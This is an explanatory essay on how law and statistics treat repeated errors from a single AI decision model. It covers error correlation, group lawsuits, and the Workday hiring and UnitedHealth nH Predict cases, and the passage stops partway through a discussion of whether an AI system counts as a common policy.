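# Repeated errors from a single AI model: group liability, correlated failure and the limits on deployment

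## Repeated errors, correlation and the ways the law groups claims

A benefits office might have a hundred clerks who together decide ten thousand claims a year. Every clerk gets some of them wrong. One misreads payslips and another forgets a deadline rule, so the mistakes have different causes and fall on different claimants. If the office instead gives all the claims to one AI model, and the model treats irregular pay as undeclared income, every claimant with irregular pay gets the same wrong answer for the same reason until somebody notices and changes the model. This is a systematic error, meaning one that a model makes whenever a certain kind of case appears.

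The office may still make fewer mistakes than it did before. Accuracy and repetition are separate matters, and much of the disagreement about AI decisions comes from people weighing them differently. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that algorithms are taking over from individual human judgment in hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice, which has made the question practical. Lawyers disagree about whether everyone hurt by a single fault should be able to sue together, and researchers and regulators disagree about whether a system whose mistakes come in bulk should have to pass stricter tests before anyone may use it.

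### Three kinds of repetition

Three different situations go by the name of repeated AI error, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the benefits office, one organisation uses one model on many people, most of whom will encounter it only once. The harm is widespread, but there is only one decision-maker to complain to and one system to repair.

One person may also encounter the same model at many institutions. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one firm after another turned down. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely similar ones. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest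 US federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also make the firms' decisions worse overall, even when that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one firm.

The person affected experiences outcome homogenization, meaning the same bad result from every decision-maker. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this by dividing the observed rate of systemic failures, in which every model in a system fails the same individual, by the rate expected from the models' accuracy alone. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three will reject one qualified applicant in a thousand. If they all use one model and give it the same information, they will all reject one in ten,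 a ratio of 100, even though each employer is as accurate as before.

Using the same algorithm at several firms does not necessarily leave more people with nothing. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the same candidate misses out in twelve, so the chance is still one in three. The result changes if every institution accepts everyone above a fixed score, because a person below the shared line is then rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that, for hiring, this amounts to assuming that varied algorithms would create more jobs. That reply is fair for jobs but weaker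 for loans or benefits, which usually have no set number of places.

Finally, different models can share errors. Two vendors might train separate products on similar records and build in the same blind spot. *Algorithmic Pluralism* counts this as monoculture too, since its definition covers similar datasets as well as similar models. This is the most awkward of the three situations for anyone seeking a remedy. An applicant gains nothing by moving on to a firm with a different supplier, and there may be no common defendant. An office that checks one model against another may also mistake their agreement for confirmation. Only measurement can establish how often separate models fail on the same cases.

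### What correlation does to the number of errors

The difference between scattered and repeated mistakes has a standard mathematical form. Let n be the number of decisions and p the probability that any one of them is wrong. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the error correlation between any two decisions: at 0, one error is no guide to whether another decision is wrong, and at 1 all the decisions are right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that expectation, is

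np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical departure from the expected number. The part before the bracket, np(1−p), is the variance for independent errors, as for tosses of a biased coin. The bracket adds the effect of pairs, since each decision can pair with n−1 others and each pairing contributes in proportion to ρ. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) gives the formula in an equivalent form and lists some of the fields that need it. Toxicologists have used such models for affected fetuses in a litter, engineers for storage machines that fail together, and banks for loans that default together.

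If n = 10,000 and p = 2%, the expected number of errors is 200. If the errors are independent, the variance is 196 and the standard deviation is 14, so a year with 250 errors would be surprising. If ρ is 0.1, the expected number is still 200, but the bracket comes to about 1,001 and the standard deviation rises to about 443.

| Error correlation ρ | Multiplier on the variance | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
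|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 443 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,400 |

Even a small correlation matters when n is large, because n multiplies it. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, gives the example of ρ = 0.01. With ten patients in a group, the correlation raises the standard error by about 4%, an increase that many analysts would ignore. With a thousand patients in a group, it more than triples the standard error. In these terms, an AI model that decides ten thousand cases is a single group of ten thousand.

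The number of errors also cannot follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 443 around an expectation of 200, because it cannot fall below zero. The likely pattern is many outcomes with few errors and a few outcomes with very many, which an official who looks only at the 2% average would miss. Statisticians often describe an uncertain error rate with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With p = 2% and ρ = 0.1, that curve puts the model's true error rate below 0.1% nearly half the time. About one time in eighteen, it puts the rate above 10%, which means more than a thousand wrong decisions.

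Nobody knows the clerks' error rates in advance either. Suppose the office knows as little about each clerk as about the model, so that ρ is 0.1 among the hundred decisions each clerk makes, but the clerks' errors are independent of one another. The standard deviation for the whole office is then about 46. Good clerks offset bad ones, which cannot happen with a single model. Real clerks share a manual and a training course, so 46 is too low for most offices, and the gap between people and model is narrower than in this example.

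### Where the correlation comes from

The value of ρ, unlike the model's size, depends largely on what the forecaster already knows.

Suppose the office has chosen its model and knows that it fails only on irregular payslips, which 2% of claimants have. If claimants arrive independently, whether claim 17 includes an irregular payslip has no bearing on whether claim 18 does. The errors are therefore independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 14, even though every error has the same cause. People arguing about repeated errors often confuse a common cause with statistical correlation. A court deciding whether claimants belong together will care mostly about the cause, while an insurer or regulator estimating how bad next year could be will care about the correlation.

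A model's errors are correlated when nobody knows its error rate beforehand. Each error is then evidence that the model is a poor one, which raises the expected chance of the next error. In the formulas of Hisakado and colleagues, with an expected error rate p = 2% and a correlation ρ = 0.1, a single observed error raises the probability that another decision is wrong from 2% to 11.8%. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, a statistical paper on grouped data, shows more generally that if observations are independent once the group is known, ρ is the variance between group averages as a share of the total variance. Here a group is all the decisions one model makes, and ρ = 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points in the unknown error rate.

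That kind of correlation shrinks with testing. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that ρ equals 1/(α+β+1), where α and β are the two parameters of the beta distribution. The sum α+β behaves like a count of cases already seen, so a ρ of 0.1 means the office knows about as much as it would after nine test cases. If the office tests the model on ten thousand more, ρ for later decisions drops to about 0.0001. The standard deviation of the number of errors in the next ten thousand claims then falls from 443 to roughly 20, if the test again puts the error rate near 2%. This assumes that the test cases resemble the live ones. If the mix of claimants changes, or the supplier updates the model, much of the old uncertainty returns.

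Similar cases can also arrive together, for example when a factory closes and its former staff all claim in the same month with the same odd payslip. Suppose the ten thousand claims come in 500 batches of twenty, and the model gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The standard deviation of the number of errors is then about 63, although the average correlation across all pairs of claims is only 0.002. Testing the model more thoroughly does not remove this effect, because it comes from the way cases reach the office.

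The same person may also apply more than once. A model that receives the same file will normally give the same answer, so reapplying rarely corrects an error. If 2,000 people apply five times each, the standard deviation rises only to about 31, but who bears the errors changes far more. The 200 expected errors now fall on about 40 people, five times each, instead of on 200 people once each. The variance of the total barely reflects this change, which is one reason to count the people affected as well as the errors.

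### The legal routes

US law mostly handles repeated model errors with tools that predate the models. Class actions and collective actions join many claims in one case. Disparate impact and pattern or practice describe what the defendant did wrong. A regulatory order doesn't require a private claimant. One lawsuit can combine several of these. In Mobley v. Workday, a case about hiring software, the applicants propose classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination alongside an age collective that more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

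In a class action, one or a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the requirements, which the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) summarises. A judge must certify the case before it can go ahead as a group suit, and the people suing must show that it qualifies. The class must be too large for everyone to join by name (more than 40 members is generally enough), and its representatives must have typical claims and no serious conflict of interest with the rest. The claims must also have commonality, a shared question whose answer helps resolve all of them at once. Nagareda (2010), in *Common Answers for Class Certification*, argued that a shared question is not enough unless one proceeding can produce a shared answer, a test that the Supreme Court adopted the next year in Wal-Mart v. Dukes.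 In the benefits office, whether the model counts irregular pay as undeclared income has one answer for everybody, but whether a claimant was entitled to the money may differ from person to person. Most classes that seek money must also show predominance, meaning that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. Members of such a class are included unless they opt out, and a federal court can award damages only to those who have standing, which requires that each of them suffered a concrete injury. A class can instead seek an injunction, a court order to act or to stop acting, if the defendant has treated the whole class in the same way. Most class actions end in a settlement, which the judge must approve.

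A collective action binds only people who opt in by filing written consent, which makes each of them a full party to the case. Workers and job applicants use it for age discrimination claims, and workers also use it for wage claims. The members must be "similarly situated", a phrase the statute leaves undefined. Many courts apply this test in two steps, with a light check before notice goes to possible members and a stricter one after the two sides exchange evidence. Other courts require more at the start. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Won’t Review Opt-In Test in Age Bias, Wage Class Suits* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the process from the drug company Eli Lilly, which described a four-way split among the appeals courts. If a judge later decertifies the collective, its members must pursue their claims individually. Workday has asked for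 decertification, and *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives March 9, 2027 as the hearing date. Successful age claimants can recover lost pay, doubled if the violation was wilful, and can obtain the job itself, but they cannot recover damages for distress.

Disparate impact is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. In employment, an applicant or employee can bring the claim after filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The agency can also sue private employers. Under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, the claimant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent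 with business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The court can order the employer to change the practice, hire the claimant and pay lost wages, but it cannot award compensatory or punitive damages. The theory suits claims about AI models because nobody has to prove intent, but it fits many repeated errors badly because the people harmed may not be a protected group. People with irregular payslips, for example, have no claim of this kind unless the error also falls more heavily on, say, one sex or race. The theory may soon change, since Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate impact liability is on its way to the Supreme Court and could have effects across employment law.

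A pattern-or-practice claim alleges that intentional discrimination was an organisation's regular procedure rather than a set of isolated acts. The federal government can bring one in its own name. Private claimants generally use this method of proof in a class action, and many courts do not let an individual suing alone rely on it. The evidence is usually statistical, supported by testimony about particular incidents. Nagareda distinguishes this kind of case from ordinary discrimination by contrasting the complaints "my company is sexist" and "my manager is sexist". An employee may be able to prove either without the other. If the claimants establish the pattern, the court presumes that each member of the group was a victim, and the employer must show otherwise person by person. Remedies include injunctions and lost pay, and because the wrong is intentional, individuals can also seek compensatory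 and punitive damages up to statutory caps. Where a model made the decisions, the obstacle is proving intent, which a court will look for in the people who chose the model, configured it or kept it running after they learned what it did.

A regulatory order comes from a public agency acting under its own statute. The agency must show that the organisation broke a rule, but it does not need a certified class or proof that people's claims are alike. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a business practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Depending on the statute, an order can require an organisation to stop using a system, correct past decisions or pay a penalty. New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools without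 a recent bias audit, carries civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills. Such penalties go to the government, so the people the system wronged receive nothing from them unless the law also provides for redress.

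## The case that one model is one practice

People can sue as a group only if something connects their claims. If clerks or managers made the decisions, claimants have to find that connection in the conduct of many separate people. But a model puts everyone through the same procedure, so a court can examine it once and apply the result to all of them. Lawyers who make this argument rely heavily on a Supreme Court case that the claimants lost.

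### Managers and tests

Wal-Mart v. Dukes came before the Supreme Court in 2011 as a class action for about 1.5 million current and former female employees, who complained that Wal-Mart paid women less than men and promoted them less often. The company left most of these decisions to local managers, and the women argued that this discretion was the practice they had in common. Kim and Eisler (2026), in the law review essay *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, explain that an employer's choice to delegate decisions can count as an employment practice, but the argument failed because the women had not shown that managers used their discretion in a common way. Thousands of managers had made subjective judgments in different ways. One might have undervalued women while another had sound reasons for each decision. Evidence about one manager would therefore have shown little about the rest, and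 no single answer could explain why each woman earned less or missed a promotion.

The Court also described a case that would have gone differently, quoting General Telephone v. Falcon (1982) on an employer that gives job applicants a biased test. A class of everyone whom the test may have harmed "clearly would satisfy the commonality and typicality requirements" of Rule 23, because whether the test is biased has the same answer for every applicant. The passage comes from a footnote in Falcon, and Wal-Mart had given no such test, so the Court was illustrating its reasoning, not ruling on tests. Claimants against an AI vendor still find the passage useful because a model that scores every applicant looks much more like a test than like thousands of managers.

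### The Workday order

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the Falcon passage in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let Derek Mobley's age discrimination claim against Workday proceed as a collective action. Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than a hundred jobs through the company's software since 2017 without getting any of them. Four other applicants over 40 said they had submitted hundreds of applications with almost no success. The collective covers everyone aged 40 or over who has applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and did not get an "employment recommendation" from it.

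Judge Lin began with the standard of proof. Federal courts in California use the two-step version of the "similarly situated" test. At the first step, claimants need only substantial allegations, backed by declarations or early evidence, that a single decision, policy or plan harmed all the members of the group. At the second, the judge examines the record about as closely as when deciding part of a case without a trial. Workday wanted a sliding scale, on which the claimants' burden would rise as more evidence came in. Judge Lin rejected this because she doubted that courts could consistently weigh competing evidence after seeing perhaps a fifth of it, and she thought a sliding scale would reward a party for withholding documents until after the ruling.

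She then found a unified policy in the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Evidence about how the system works, and how applicants over forty fare under it, would bear on the disparity, the practice and the causal link between them for every member. She cited Stockwell v. San Francisco, a 2014 case in which police officers over forty challenged a promotion policy. The federal appeals court for the western states held that a uniform policy with an alleged disparate impact raises a common question. The policy has that effect for all the members or for none, so their claims "rise and fall together". Stockwell was a class action, which requires commonality, and that is harder to show than the similarity required for a collective. Judge Lin reasoned that Mobley's claim therefore passed the easier test. She did not have to consider predominance,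 because preliminary certification of a collective does not require it.

Workday objected that the collective had no members, because its software recommends nobody. The judge pointed to the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant with a "low" result could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend, even if the software cannot reject anybody by itself. She left the two sides to work out which applicants count as not recommended.

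Workday also argued that no uniform policy exists, since each employer can switch the AI features on or off. Judge Lin answered that the collective already excludes applicants whom the AI never assessed. It also excludes applicants screened solely on an employer's own criteria, because Workday's product would then do no more than a spreadsheet does.

Another feature, the Assessment Connector, raised a related difficulty. It allegedly learns which candidates each employer disfavours and recommends fewer of them, so any bias would vary with the employer's existing staff. The judge replied that in nearly every large disparate impact case, some regions or divisions show a weaker effect than others, or none. She cited a suit over promotions at the retailer Costco, in which Costco's own expert had found regions with no sign of discrimination. The court there still accepted nationwide statistics,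 partly because Costco's top management set its promotion practices. The judge left the question of whether Workday's system in fact operates in a unified way for the later stage.

Finally, Workday argued that the applicants differed, since some had not met the minimum requirements for every job and some had received interviews or offers. Judge Lin held that these differences matter less here than in a case about intentional discrimination, because a disparate impact claimant does not have to prove at the outset that she was qualified. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, and an applicant can suffer it even if she would not have got the job. That gives her standing to seek an injunction, provided she means to apply through Workday again. The judge acknowledged that it may not give her standing to seek damages, and suggested that a trial could settle liability and the injunction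 for the whole group before addressing individual losses.

The judge, quoting the Supreme Court, said the "sole consequence" of preliminary certification is that potential members receive notice and may join. She did not find that the software disadvantages older applicants, or that Workday rather than its customers would be responsible if it does. Workday had also warned that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period. She replied that the number of alleged victims was no reason to leave them uninformed. Workday has asked for decertification, so a stricter examination is still to come.

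### Matching the model to the law

Kim and Eisler take the order as evidence for the broader claim that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people, whereas most legal scholars who write about algorithms worry that civil rights law cannot cope with them. Kim and Eisler attribute the better fit to the consistency, replicability and flatness of algorithms.

They use "consistency" to mean that an algorithm applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone. A manager might rate two identical résumés differently because of tiredness or the order in which they arrived. Such inconsistency makes a disparity harder to prove, because it adds noise to the statistics and lets an employer argue that the pattern comes from many unrelated choices. With an algorithm, an expert can run the model on a population, separate the results by race or age, and apply a standard significance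 test.

Replicability means that someone with access to the model can rerun it with the same or altered inputs. This helps plaintiffs meet the requirement to identify a particular practice. Kim and Eisler regard that requirement as the most persistent obstacle in this area of law, and the women who sued Wal-Mart failed to meet it. A model that an expert can specify and rerun meets it almost by definition. An employer that pleads business necessity can no longer appeal vaguely to a manager's overall judgment, and has to defend particular features and their weights. A less discriminatory alternative is also easier to find than it would be for a human manager, because an expert can remove a feature that correlates with race, retrain the model on more representative data, and measure the change.

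Kim and Eisler use "flatness" to mean that a model runs as a single process. A manager's decision might combine written criteria, prejudice, office culture and mood, any of which could have produced a disparity. A model has one set of inputs and one set of weights, which makes it easier to prove what caused the disparity. Kim and Eisler also use flatness to answer the complaint that AI models are black boxes. Courts developed disparate impact to judge practices by their results, because they could not see inside employers' minds either. The plaintiff's opening case needs only the model's inputs and outputs. If the model's own engineers cannot explain it, that is a problem for the employer, who has to justify using it.

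This last property is the least secure of the three when people act on the model's output. Workday's customers see a score and may follow, discount or ignore it, so rejections also depend on the kind of mixed human judgment that flatness excludes. A claimant can prove that the scores are skewed without proving that the skew kept anyone from getting an interview.

Few claims of this kind have succeeded so far. Kim and Eisler argue that the law is adequate but plaintiffs lack data. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who suspect it see only their own result, while the claim depends on results for whole groups. Mobley had unusual clues, since many of his rejections arrived outside business hours and one came less than an hour after he applied. Kim and Eisler would let testers submit fictitious applications and sue over the results, as the Supreme Court has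 allowed in housing since 1982. They would also require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report outcomes by protected group, and give regulators a right to obtain aggregate results, but not source code.

Their diagnosis fits the applicant who never finds out, but it fits Mobley less well because he is already obtaining evidence through the court and still has to fight to keep the collective together. Kim and Eisler mention legal obstacles, such as limits on standing, trade secret objections and uncertainty over whether a vendor is liable, but treat them as secondary. Their argument also depends on disparate impact claims remaining available, though the federal executive has said it will no longer pursue them. It covers only disparities between protected groups. The claimants with irregular payslips could use the same consistent, rerunnable evidence to prove that the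 model failed them, but they would need another law to sue under.

### Models that sample and models that change

The claim of consistency is easiest to accept for a fixed scoring formula. Language models usually choose each piece of their answer at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same résumé can receive different verdicts on different runs. Kim and Eisler accept that the same input can yield different outputs, but they describe the outputs of algorithms as deterministic when they discuss replicability. They settle on the view that a language model draws from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across many people stays stable even though single results vary. They cite a study in which, by their account, language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

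Simple arithmetic supports this case where groups are concerned. Suppose a model assesses 10,000 younger and 10,000 older applicants, and its probability of recommending an applicant is 40% for the younger group and 35% for the older. Random sampling would typically shift that five-point gap by no more than about 0.7 of a point, so an expert could easily detect it. With only a hundred applicants in each group, the typical shift would be almost seven points, which could easily hide the gap. Sampling therefore strengthens the argument for bringing claims together, since an applicant who sues alone may have no way to tell bias from bad luck.

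Sampling causes more trouble when the court turns to individuals. In this example, 6,500 older applicants go without a recommendation, and 500 of them would have received one if the model had treated the groups alike. If the model gave fixed answers, an expert could alter the clues to age in each file, rerun the model and see whose result changed. With a model that samples, rerunning the files might show that an applicant's chance would have been 40% instead of 35%, but nobody could say whether she was among the 500. That difference is good evidence of unequal competition, the injury the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on for an injunction, but much weaker evidence that any given person lost a job.

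Updates are a more serious problem for the idea of one practice, because the distribution stays fixed only until somebody changes the model. The Mobley collective goes back to September 2020, long enough for hiring software to change a good deal. The five-point gap could be the average of two versions that each handled half of the applicants, one with a ten-point gap and the other with none. The pooled statistics would look the same, but half of the older applicants would have faced no disparity, so their claims would not succeed or fail together with the others'. A court could divide the group by version if the vendor has kept the old versions and a record of which one assessed each applicant. Without both, nobody can rerun the model that an applicant faced, and much of the advantage of replicability is lost.

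Judge Lin's answer about Costco may also apply to different versions of a system, if a weak effect in one year is treated like a weak effect in one region. That comparison works only if the vendor adjusted a system whose basic design stayed the same, rather than giving a new product the old name. The Assessment Connector is an even harder case because, on Mobley's own account, it adapts to each employer's preferences, so different customers may in effect be using different models. A court could treat their shared method of learning as the common practice, but the claimants would then have to prove that the method tends to produce bias, and results from one employer's version would not be enough.

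### Asking who decided

A group can also share a question that doesn't depend on how well the model performs. Patients and their families filed Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 over a program called nH Predict. Potter (2026) gives the background from an industry critic's standpoint in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died.

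The suit is best known for the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be far lower. A court would have to review patients' medical records one at a time to find it, and that kind of individual inquiry defeats a class action.

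The claims that remain in the case avoid this. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealthcare's policy documents described claim decisions as the work of "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reported that the judge treated this as a matter of "basic contract principles". The question is whether the company kept its word about who would decide. If it replaced clinicians with software, it broke the same promise to every patient, including those whose denials were medically correct, but the claim fails for everyone if clinicians did decide.

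UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It asked the court to resolve what it called a "straightforward" question for the eight named plaintiffs before anyone gathered evidence about the class. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in her September *Order* (2025). Citing *Dukes*, she noted that the facts that decide whether a class can proceed often overlap with those that decide who wins, and she thought the company's plan could make the plaintiffs argue the same points twice.

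On March 9, 2026, Judge Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including records on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, what the company's internal AI Review Board did, and how much the company expected to save when it bought naviHealth, the program's developer (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must go back to 2017, two years before it says it began using the program, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. Judge Elkins noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. That timing suggests the program mattered, though a stricter policy applied by human reviewers could have had the same effect.

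She let UnitedHealth withhold the program's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it. She also refused a request for documents on whether nH Predict met accepted standards of medical practice. These rulings also help show the nature of the claim, because a plaintiff would badly need this material to prove that the model was wrong but can manage without it to prove that the model replaced a doctor.

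Differences in how people used the software could still prevent the patients from suing as a class. Thousands of medical directors and care coordinators took part in the denials. Some may have reviewed files carefully while others accepted the predicted number of days, so who decided would vary from patient to patient, much as it did among Wal-Mart's managers. The plaintiffs' best reply is evidence that the company left its staff little choice. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Judge Elkins ordered the company to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who make recommendations on this care. She also ordered it to name the people involved in the denials for 300 members of the proposed class, because doing so for every member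 would have been a heavy burden. If the 300 are a random sample and reviewers followed the program in every case, the true rate of departures is very probably below 1%. If reviewers departed from it in half the cases, the court would have to consider each patient separately.

The plaintiffs also have a theory of loss that would apply to the whole class. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid premiums for a review process they did not get, and so overpaid whether or not a particular denial was justified. An expert could then estimate one "price premium" without reading any medical files. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging prices a company has filed with a regulator. On September 1, 2026, Judge Elkins allowed the company to add this defence without deciding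 whether it is sound.

The court is still some way from deciding whether to certify the class. UnitedHealth got an extra month, until April 29, to produce its documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip, because on September 1 the judge moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence from September 14 to October 14 and told both sides to propose extensions of the other deadlines, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

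Patients have brought similar suits against two other large insurers. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a class action on nearly identical facts, according to Potter. In California, members of Cigna plans allege that an algorithm called PxDx did work that their plans had promised a medical director would do (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A *Minute Order* (2026) in that case set October 15, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' certification motion and gave Cigna until December 23 to oppose it. In both the UnitedHealth and Cigna cases, the contract-based argument depends on what the insurer told its members. An insurer that openly reserved the right to let software decide would not have broken such a promise, even if many of its denials were wrong.

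## The case that a shared model does not make a shared injury

Suppose the model in the benefits office wrongly counts irregular pay as undeclared income for 200 claimants. A clerk spots the mistake in 50 of the files and corrects it. Another 30 claimants have too much in savings to qualify, so even a perfect model would have refused them. The model made the same error in all 200 cases, but only 120 claimants lost money because of it. A company facing a group suit can therefore admit that everyone dealt with one piece of software and still insist that the court examine what happened to each person. Workday goes further and denies that there was a single piece of software.

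### Workday's filings of November 2026

On September 14, 2026, the applicants asked Judge Lin to certify their classes, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer people who resemble current employees. Workday disputes this. Bot Mutiny describes two filings Workday made on November 10, one opposing the classes and the other asking the judge to decertify the age collective.

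Workday first objects that the applicants have grouped several products together. Besides Candidate Skills Match, they challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch, which brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data. Each of the more than 11,500 organisations that use Workday's software also chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. Proof that Spotlight disadvantages older people would therefore show little about Fetch, where the harm would be a missed invitation instead of a rejection. A judge could divide the applicants by feature, but each smaller group would then need its own evidence of a disparity.

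Workday also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It had similarly told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications and that customers keep "full control and human oversight". Workday is not the employer, so the applicants argue that employers made it their agent by handing over part of the hiring. Workday answers that a court could judge this only job by job, since recruiters and hiring managers at each firm decide whom to reject. An earlier court found similar reasoning persuasive when it refused to certify a hiring discrimination class against the IT company HCL. According to Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022), HCL's clients had also evaluated many of the candidates, and a client's feedback might have led to the rejection.

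To belong to the age collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. In its filing on the collective, Workday argues that "there is no evidence" this happened to the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who opted in, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to the company. It adds that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained from the other side contains no ages. If that is accurate, the gap is serious, since comparing the software's results for older and younger applicants requires knowing their ages.

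Finally, Workday points to the applicants' own declarations, which report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. The company argues that if applicants fared just as badly where the features were off, the features cannot explain their treatment.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because most job applications are rejected anyway. The applicants cite a Workday witness's testimony that the company's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one offer for every thirteen applications. Suppose the software cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 7.6% to 6.6%. The effect would be large across millions of people, but researchers would need results from roughly 10,000 applications at each type of employer to have a good chance of detecting it. A set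 of declarations would look the same with or without the effect. Workday's comparison does show that a long run of rejections is not enough evidence to blame the software.

The same figures give the applicants some answer to the objection that nobody can tell who was scored. Of the roughly 600 employers in the declarations, 18% had enabled a feature. If that share is typical, someone who applied to ten Workday employers chosen at random had about an 87% chance of applying to at least one that had enabled a feature, and someone who applied to a hundred almost certainly did. That does not establish that the feature was running on the day they applied or that it processed their file. Workday and its customers hold most of the records that could show this. According to a January 2026 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the applicants complained that Workday had produced documents late or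 incompletely, and that they were still waiting for "bias audit documents, data and analysis".

The applicants answer the other objections by arguing that the common practice lies a level above the settings. In an early motion that HR Dive quotes, they attributed any systematic disparity in scoring to "Workday's policy of using algorithmic decision-making tools". Their allegation about training on existing workforces supports the same argument, since one method of learning could skew many differently configured products in the same direction. They can also rely on Judge Lin's view in 2025 that competing on unequal terms is itself the injury. On that view, they need not prove that a recruiter followed the score, but they must still prove that there was one. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

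### Three reasons to doubt a common policy

*The Class Action Implications of AI-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the defendants' point more generally. Stuart Gurrea and Nicolas Suarez, economists at the consulting firm Secretariat who testify in discrimination cases, give three reasons why an AI system may not amount to a common policy.

First, employers often add their own view of an applicant's interpersonal skills or fit with the company, so the final decision mixes a model's output with individual judgment. Gurrea and Suarez accept that this depends on how an employer uses the system. If software automatically rejected every applicant above a certain age and nobody reviewed the results, those applicants could plausibly have faced a common policy.

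The second reason is that a vendor may train a separate model on each employer's hiring history and tailor it to that employer's idea of a successful applicant. Pooling statistics across employers could then hide opposite effects, such as one model favouring younger people and another favouring older ones.

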